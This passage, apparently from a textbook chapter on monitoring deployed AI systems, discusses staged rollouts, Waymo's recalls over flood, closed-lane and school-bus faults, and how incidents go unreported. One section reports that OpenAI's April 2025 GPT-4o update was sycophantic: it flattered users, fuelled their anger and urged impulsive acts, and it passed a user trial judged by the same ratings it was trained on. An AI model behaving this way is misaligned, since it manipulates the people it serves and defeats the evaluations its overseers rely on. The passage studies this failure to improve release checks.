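Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, did something like this after a single event. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars detected water possibly too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car slowed but didn't stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a notice Waymo filed with the American road safety regulator, the company restricted driving the same day at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later it decided on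 a recall. The restriction works regardless of why the car didn't stop, so Waymo could apply it before it had a final fix.

Other organisations can learn of such findings from incident databases. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, OECD's *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026), describes robotaxis that drove into closed construction zones on freeways. A rival company could read it and test its own cars at closed ramps. The entry's AI-generated summary mentions "multiple incidents" without explaining each one, so engineers would also need the original recall notice.

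### What a small first stage can detect

In a *staged rollout*, the developer gives a new version to a small group first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. By the rule of three, a 95 per cent chance of at least one report requires about

3 / (p × r)

uses. If 1 per cent of users get the new version of the popular service, they produce 10,000 uses a day. For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses, with 5 per cent of occurrences reported, the stage needs 60,000 uses, or six days. For a fault that occurs once in 10 million uses, it would need 600 million, which would take more than 160 years.

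The first stage also has to include the conditions the system will face in the next. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas. Experience in the other eight could not show how the cars would behave at a closed freeway ramp.

### An update that agreed too much

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

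The company had checked the update in several ways before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No measure of sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
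| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI released an update despite a few testers' negative impressions because users in the trial had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

A larger trial probably wouldn't have helped. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial judged the model by the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the trial.

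OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update to all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. If OpenAI had limited the update to 1 per cent of users for the first week, roughly 5 million people would have had access to it instead of 500 million, and a fault this common would still have produced many complaints.

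OpenAI had foreseen the hazard of sycophancy but hadn't tested for it. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI also acknowledges that staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. They were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release checks didn't yet include this work.

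OpenAI also noticed but discounted a vague warning. Testers had worried about the model's tone and style, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. OpenAI seems to have foreseen the seriousness of the fault least of all. Many more people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and the company hadn't made this use a priority.

A longer hazard list would therefore have helped little. OpenAI needed a test for a hazard it already knew about, and a rule that a bad result could stop the release. It later promised both, including a commitment to block launches based on testers' judgements even when the metrics look good. This comes from OpenAI's own account, published a week after the release. Its explanation of the causes is tentative, but its admissions are credible because they don't flatter the company.

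### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The company then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Yet Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that, by Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers in more than 270 million driverless miles through June.

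Waymo had known about the hazard for months. The history below comes mainly from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July, and from two articles about its November recall: Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
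| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decided on a recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installed new software, and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
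| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents occurred |
| 6 November | Waymo updated the software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed |
| 11 November | The DMV's order took effect |

According to Sataua, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. This may be the event that the recall documents date to 9 November. The DMV also cited a car that tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic.

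By November Waymo knew about the hazard and had tested for it. The company had also twice restricted freeway driving, recalled its cars and changed their software, but these fixes weren't good enough. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson cites "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, which continued despite the earlier restrictions and corrections. It isn't clear from the recall notice whether anyone at Waymo had listed the hazard before April, but roadworks are an obvious thing to plan for.

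According to the notice, the cars in Phoenix hadn't recognised the closure signs. In the Bay Area, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The June update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Cars could still enter construction zones in October, perhaps for other reasons. Without the number of freeway miles in each period, nobody outside the company can tell whether the update made these entries rarer. Keeping the cars off freeways removes the hazard whatever the cause, and Waymo adopted this interim remedy in November.

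The good safety record and the ban are compatible. The crash figures average over all kinds of driving, and a car that enters a closed lane without injuring anyone doesn't make the average worse. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents, but with so few incidents the injury rate could be as high as 24 per cent per incident, at 95 per cent confidence (the exact version of the rule of three, 1 − 0.05^(1/11)). The rate could be higher still, because the formula assumes independent incidents, and three cars at one closure aren't independent.

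TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles also found that Waymo's cars crash less, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles when the software and vehicles keep changing. Waymo's figures for 270 million miles end in June, when it installed the new freeway software.

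If Waymo's safety advantage holds on freeways, the ban also increases the risk for passengers who switch to human drivers. The DMV was concerned with the workers in the construction zones, who are exposed to the cars without choosing to ride in one.

### How much goes unreported

The 5 per cent reporting rate in the calculations is an assumption. Measuring the real rate for AI would require a count of incidents that doesn't depend on reports. The Waymo cases suggest that collisions reach the regulator quickly, but dangerous behaviour without a collision may not.

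American rules require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day, filed the required report five days later and described the injuries as minor.

According to Michigan Public (2025), the regulator opened an investigation in October 2025 in response to a media report that cars were passing stopped school buses. An Atlanta television station had broadcast a video of this in September. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* records that the fault was in the software from the release of 20 August until that of 5 November, a period of 77 days. None of the cars had hit anyone while passing a bus, so crash reports would not have revealed the problem.

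Austin school district officials counted at least five more violations after Waymo's update meant to fix the fault, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Comparing their list with Waymo's would give a capture–recapture estimate of how many violations both missed.

Database entries are a poor substitute for such a count. The OECD's single entry about the summer recall covers at least 13 cars that drove into construction zones. Entries also depend on what becomes public, and strangers can more easily notice a taxi among traffic cones than a wrong sentence in a discharge letter.

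The hospital could measure its reporting rate. Suppose a pharmacist reviews 1,000 randomly chosen discharges and finds 20 errors, only one of which staff had reported. The estimated reporting rate is 5 per cent, but with so few errors the true rate could be from about 0.1 to 25 per cent. A larger review would narrow this range.

### When waiting for incidents fails

Even with perfect reporting, the developer learns about a fault only after it has occurred. That may be tolerable for a missing follow-up appointment, but not for an accident that kills thousands. Near misses can provide an earlier warning. If 100 cars enter closed lanes for every one that hits a worker, the company has many chances to act before a worker is hit. A disaster with no milder version gives no such warning, so developers have to rely on analysis and on safeguards put in place beforehand.

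Slow and widespread harms are hard to notice in individual cases. Suppose 1 per cent of patients on blood thinners have a serious bleed within months of discharge, and the assistant raises this to 1.2 per cent. No doctor could tell which bleeds were the extra ones. The hospitals would have to compare patients whose orders the assistant drafted with similar patients whose orders it didn't. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, they would need about 43,000 patients in each group. If the 40 hospitals discharge 200 patients on blood thinners a day and split them equally between the groups, the comparison would take 430 days.

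By then the developer may have replaced the model several times. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks. If the average wait for a report is 200 days, the chance that one arrives within ten weeks is about 30 per cent. A report about an old version is still useful, because the new version may have the same fault. The hospital should keep the record behind every confirmed error and test each new version on these records before installing it.
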